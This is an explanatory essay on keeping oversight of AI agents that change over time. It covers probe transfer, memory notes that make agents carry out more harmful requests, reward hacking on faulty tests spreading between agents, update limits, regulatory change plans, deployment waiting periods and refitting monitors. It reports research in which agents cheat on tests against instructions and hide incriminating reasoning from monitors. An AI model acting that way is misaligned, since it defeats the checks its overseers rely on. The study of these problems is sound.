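Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained a probe on one model and used it on another, which might differ in size and come from a different company. Two such models may not have the same number of activations, so the probe won't work directly on the second model.

To solve this, they choose a few hundred example texts, called *anchors*, and run them through both models. They then describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors, so with 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles in any model. In the example with two activations, turning everything by 90 degrees leaves the angles between prompts unchanged, so a probe that reads angles would still work.

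On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of their above-chance performance on each type of task. On one set of safety data, for example, the AUC was 0.949 for probes trained on the same model and 0.864 for transferred ones. But transfer can fail without an obvious reason. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of 0.52 when moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. A supervisor without labelled examples from the new model could not directly tell that the monitor had failed.

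Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen models and found that the anchored probes degraded less than ordinary ones. They used the same refusal data as Duan, whose refusal probes were already the most stable, so this test doesn't show whether anchors would keep a probe for personal data working.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. Many agent systems write a short summary after each task of how the agent did it, then add the most relevant summaries to the prompt when a similar task comes up.

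In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect such notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On BrowserART, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the harmful requests without notes and 50 percent with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 23 percent. Any one of these rises could be partly due to chance, but all seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks.

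A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra description of the same length in the agent's instructions. In this experiment, which used a different memory system, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37 percent at the start, 51 percent with notes and 38 percent with the extra description. The content of the notes evidently caused most of the rise. The result was less clear in simulated household tasks, where GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2 percent to 27.9 percent with notes and to 23.4 percent with the extra description. Length alone could explain about a third of that increase.

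This is probably because notes from harmless tasks describe how to get things done but rarely cover when to refuse. The agent on the company's servers might record that deleting old snapshots is a quick way to free disk space. The note is accurate, and following it was harmless when there were three good backups, but it becomes dangerous when only one is left.

Greater willingness to act explains only part of the change. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that in some, the notes had merely helped the agent write its commands in the right format. In those cases, the agent had apparently been safe before only because it was incompetent. Such cases made up 5 percent of the safe-to-unsafe changes for GPT-4o on BrowserART and 39 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tasks.

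The unsafe rate rose early as notes accumulated and never returned to its starting level. Retrieving more notes for each task raised the rate further. Adding notes about requests the agent had refused kept the rate down, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

The language model's rule for turning a prompt into an action is the same, and only the prompt has changed. But a supervisor who sees the same request go to the same version of the model would expect the same behaviour. A policy model needs the stored notes as an input to predict the agent correctly. There is little research on longer periods. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found few that test whether a harmful influence returns after someone removes it and the agent keeps learning.

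### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also change because of what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

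Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code and whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but the other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

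A low rate of cheating among single agents is therefore weak evidence about how a team will behave. Suppose each of 16 agents independently has a 7 percent chance of cheating. The chance that at least one of them cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69 percent. If the check accepts that cheat and the other agents can see it, most of the team may cheat in the next round.

Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them code that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, so apparent permission mattered. But copying remained common, and even a cheat marked as rejected gives agents a method to copy. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated, so catching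 a cheat is not enough if other agents can read it.

Adding one sentence to the instructions also made cheating much more common. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Without that sentence, four of 68 did. A supervisor who looked for changes in the model's weights, or even in its memory, would have missed this effect.

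The habit carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one planted cheater. No code carried an "accepted" label, and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 percent. Warnings had much less effect once the check had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite a warning. On a second problem,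 every agent in the networks followed the rule, so the spread isn't inevitable. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it remains unclear how often cheating would start to spread this way in ordinary use.

### Successive versions of frontier models

Most of the probe experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The strongest commercial models are probably far larger, and outside researchers can't read their activations. Nobody has published a comparable test of how long a probe keeps working on these models.

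There is also little evidence on how well a forecast of one frontier model's behaviour holds for the next. The best evidence comes from the deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues. GPT-5.2's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as the simulation did, but less well where the rates had changed a lot. The rates that varied most also changed more between successive models than during one model's deployment.

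Other researchers track how behaviour changes without trying to forecast it. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran the same tests on models released over four years, for a few dollars or less per model. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended mainly on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that built it.

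Patterns like these can reverse. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a language or a dance, and measured how unusual each model's choices were. Claude models became more conventional over several generations, with scores falling from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. The next generation's scores rose to between 1.67 and 1.98, which someone extrapolating the earlier trend would not have predicted.

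A few measurements of the new model can make a forecast considerably more accurate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of new models from those of older ones. For eight models released in early 2025, the median error was between 10 and 25 percent when the method was given one of the new model's scores, and between 1 and 5 percent when it was given ten. These benchmarks measure ability, which may well be easier to predict than misbehaviour.

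## What can a supervisor do when its model is out of date?

When an update to the AI system makes a supervisor's model of it out of date, people can restrict the update, delay it until the supervisor has caught up, or let it go ahead and trust the old model less. They can also try to build a new model sooner. A company that rents its agent has fewer options than the vendor, because it can't influence how the agent is trained and may not see the new version before its general release.

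### Limiting each update

Suppose an update changes what the agent on the servers does with a probability of at most 0.001 per action. Over a run of 200 actions, the chance that the new version ever departs from the old one is then at most

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Until the new version of the system acts differently from the old one, the old forecast still applies, because the old version could have produced the same run. After that, the supervisor has to allow for the worst case. If the supervisor's old model forecast a 1 percent risk of harm for the run, the true risk may be as high as 19 percent.

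To add no more than one percentage point of risk, the update could change only about one action in 20,000. The changes also add up across updates. After ten updates of the original size, the probability that the agent departs from the version the supervisor knows may reach 0.01 per action, and the bound for 200 actions rises to 87 percent.

This is pessimistic, since most departures are harmless. For example, the new version might compress the logs in a different order. But the supervisor can discount harmless departures only if it can predict which ones the update will cause, which requires a change model.

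Reinforcement learning researchers limit updates for a similar reason. They train a policy on data from its current version, and those data become less reliable the further an update moves the policy. *Trust-region methods* restrict how far one update may go. The usual measure is the KL divergence, K, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. By a standard inequality, the probability of a departure is at most √(K/2) per action. If K is 0.01, this bound is about 0.07, so a departure within 200 actions could be almost certain. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would require a K of 0.000002. A limit that keeps training stable can therefore be far too loose for a supervisor, and a training run may contain thousands of such updates.

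Nobody seems able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a language model's behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, know of no technique that puts a limit on this change in advance, and they doubt that one will appear soon. They suggest measuring the change afterwards by comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to the same questions. A supervisor could then reject an update that changed the model too much. If neither version acts at random and both choose the same action in 3,000 recorded situations, the supervisor can be 95 percent confident that they would differ in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar situations.

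A tight limit also blocks improvements. If the agent does something dangerous in one action out of 100, an update that corrects this has to change at least 1% of its actions.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply again, which is impractical for AI software that is retrained often. Instead, the manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, give the methods for developing, testing and introducing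 them, and assess their effects.

Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. According to the FDA, plans can cover both automatic and manual updates. The agency can set performance requirements for the updated device and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any planned changes, so that a series of small updates can't gradually change the standard.

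Such a plan combines a change model with a test. The manufacturer has to state what kind of change it will make and which test results would be acceptable, but it doesn't have to predict exactly how the software will behave after retraining. This is fairly easy for a program that reads X-rays, because the manufacturer can run each new version on the same labelled images. A vendor could also write a plan for the agent on the servers. The plan might allow retraining on recent logs, require 6,000 simulated runs with a full disk, and forbid release if the agent deletes the last backup in any of them. Writing a plan is much harder for an agent whose customers may ask it to do almost anything.

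The EU AI Act has a matching provision. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn, if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered them. The exemption is untested in practice because the high-risk rules apply only from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in other products (Data Protection Report, 2026).

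Even an approved change to one system can make another system's model out of date. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first program's maker retrains it on newer data under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program may then perform worse, even though nobody changed it, because its makers tested it with the old risk scores.

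CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad definition saves the provider work later, but it gives the regulator less information about future changes. General-purpose systems often have no original assessment at all, so there is nothing to compare a modified version with.

### Waiting periods

Delaying updates to an agent can help its supervisor more than making the agent change more slowly. In the earlier example where the agent's rate of risky behaviour changed by up to 0.1 percentage points per episode, the best estimate had an error of about 9.5 points. If the agent changed half as fast, the error would still be 7.5 points. If the vendor instead released its changes together every 1,000 episodes, the company could test each release for 250 episodes before using it. This would reduce the typical error to about 3.2 points, and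 the estimate would stay valid until the next release, but the company would have to use an older version for longer and pay for the tests.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better models that do the same in turn. He said that models can't yet do this without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and Amodei recommends that legislation require 60 to 90 days at first.

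*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development but not stopping it. It calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are large.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow research, and any benefit to monitoring is secondary. Two other decisions fit a supervisor's problem more closely. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic limited internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. These delays end when the supervisor is ready, which is better in principle than a fixed date, but outsiders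 can check a date much more easily than whether a company's monitoring is ready.

Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how many episodes a laboratory can test in that time. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, the laboratory needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure, or some 2,100 a day. That is feasible for short tasks, because many copies can run at once, but each copy can complete a week-long task only twice. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting with 10 days and possibly increasing to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, including those involving memory, long tasks and large groups of agents.

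The main outside criticism is that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but research continues in the meantime, and Lifland expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for longer ones.

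Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits wouldn't add that much time. Their figures come from the same forecasting model as Lifland's, so the two analyses don't independently confirm each other, but their explanation for the small effect is convincing whatever the exact numbers are.

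Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that the safety practices Anthropic hopes rivals will copy are woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead makes everyone else race too.

It is also hard to verify that a company is really waiting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post about the training delay, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any such rule needs auditors who can check how a company uses its computing power, because the company could otherwise do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors.

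An alternative is to cap the share of computing power a company uses for making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. Using both would help a supervisor, because a cap slows the arrival of new versions and a waiting period leaves time to test each one.

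### The case against waiting

One argument against slowing research is that other ways to reduce the risk may require less sacrifice. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. If the laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research early on, new capabilities still arrive on the same dates. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

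These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that rate. The model also treats safety as general knowledge that accumulates. But a supervisor that has to observe each new version needs time with that version, and more computing power can replace only some of that time.

Competition is the more common objection. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is in computing power, where the US leads China by about nine to one. Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already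 delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and less to steal.

These replies are reasonable for countries, but they don't help a company that waits while its American rivals carry on. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. The argument from competition therefore supports common rules more strongly than it counts against waiting.

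The main safety objection to delaying an update is that the update may fix something dangerous. Suppose the current agent causes harm once in 1,000 episodes, and an update has a 90 percent chance of halving that rate and a 10 percent chance of introducing a new fault. Releasing the update untested is worse on average than keeping the old version if the faulty agent would cause harm more than once in about 180 episodes. A fault that serious would show up within 550 test episodes 95 percent of the time, so the company can rule it out without a long delay. If the fault would be milder than that, the company should release the update at once, unless it can reduce the danger another way.

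While testing the new version, a supervisor can often take away the permission that makes the old one dangerous. For emergencies, annawang's proposal lets an auditor approve the early use of one named version for one specific incident. A public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

### Relying less on the old model

If the update can't wait, the company can still change how much depends on its forecasts, and it should do so as soon as the vendor announces the update. Without an announcement, the company would have to detect the update from the agent's behaviour, which may take hundreds of episodes, so a contract that requires advance notice is very useful.

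The mildest response is to widen the margin of error. In the earlier example of pausing the agent during reviews, the company could skip a pause when the estimated risk was 0.0003 or lower, because the threshold was 0.0005 and the model's estimate could be off by 0.0002. If the update might have doubled that error to 0.0004, the company can skip the pause only when the estimate is 0.0001 or lower.

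It is hard to know how much wider the margin should be. A guarantee that the update changes at most one action in 1,000 isn't enough, because it allows an extra risk of 0.4 percent over the four actions the agent takes during a review, which is eight times the threshold.

The supervisor can also predict fewer actions ahead. With the same guarantee, the chance of a departure is at most 18 percent over 200 actions but at most 2 percent over 20, so the old model may still predict the agent's next actions fairly well. After that, the supervisor can assume that the agent might do anything it has permission to do. This produces more false alarms than a long forecast, but the supervisor still considers delayed harm. If the agent proposes to shorten the backup period, the supervisor needs only a world model to predict what the nightly clean-up job will delete.

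A stronger measure is to require a person's approval for every irreversible action. The list of these actions depends on the servers, not the agent, so it stays accurate unless the update gives the agent new tools. Approval requires human attention, which faded in Anthropic's study as requests accumulated. It therefore suits a handful of deletions a day better than hundreds of routine commands.

If a fallback exists, the supervisor can stop using the policy model and filter for the worst case instead. Updating the learner makes a safety filter out of date only if the new version reaches situations where the filter's world model is wrong. A more capable agent may well do that, much as the learner in *Road Runner* outgrew its blocker.

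Worst-case filtering also blocks harmless actions, and sometimes it can't last. A freeze on all deletions works only until the disk fills up. Before then, the company has to refit its model, put an engineer in charge of deletions or go back to the old version of the agent. For harms without a fallback, such as publishing a password, the safest choice is to withhold the relevant permission until the company has refitted its model.

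### Refitting faster with AI

AI can shorten the time a supervisor spends with an outdated model. Some repairs, such as realigning a probe, need little new data, but building a new policy model requires many observations of the updated agent. A language model can collect these observations by writing test situations, running copies of the agent in them and labeling the results. If each copy finishes 20 episodes a day, 100 copies take 15 days to complete 30,000 episodes, and 1,000 copies take a day and a half.

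Tests can reveal a change in the agent before release, whereas a supervisor who only watches has to wait for it to appear in ordinary use. But the tests have to resemble real use, and testing many copies of the agent on similar tasks provides less evidence than the number of copies suggests.

The new model may also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If an AI labeller fails to recognise a certain kind of harm, a monitor trained on its labels will probably miss that harm too. Another check helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of those actions get past both. If the checks come from the same language model and miss the same actions, 10 percent still get through.

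An update to the learner can also make the labels unreliable. If the new version puts less incriminating information in its written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does, a monitor refitted on labels that rely on that reasoning may overstate the improvement.

Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly, but Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI nebulous. He also doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Refitting a monitor is a much narrower task than these, and people can check the result.

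The company can test the new monitor on a set of dangerous actions that people have labelled and that the AI never sees during refitting. If the monitor flags all 300 actions in such a set, its miss rate on actions of that kind is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Engineers have to keep adding to the set, because a new version of the agent may find new ways to do harm. It is also sensible to have an older model, or one from another vendor, label the data used for refitting, so that the updated agent has no part in building its own monitor. An older model may be less capable, but the company has more evidence about how it behaves.

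A monitor that retrains itself every night is also a changing AI system that needs oversight. CERRE includes replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds among the changes that could affect whether a high-risk system still complies with the EU AI Act, so the company might need an approved change plan for its monitor as well as its agent.
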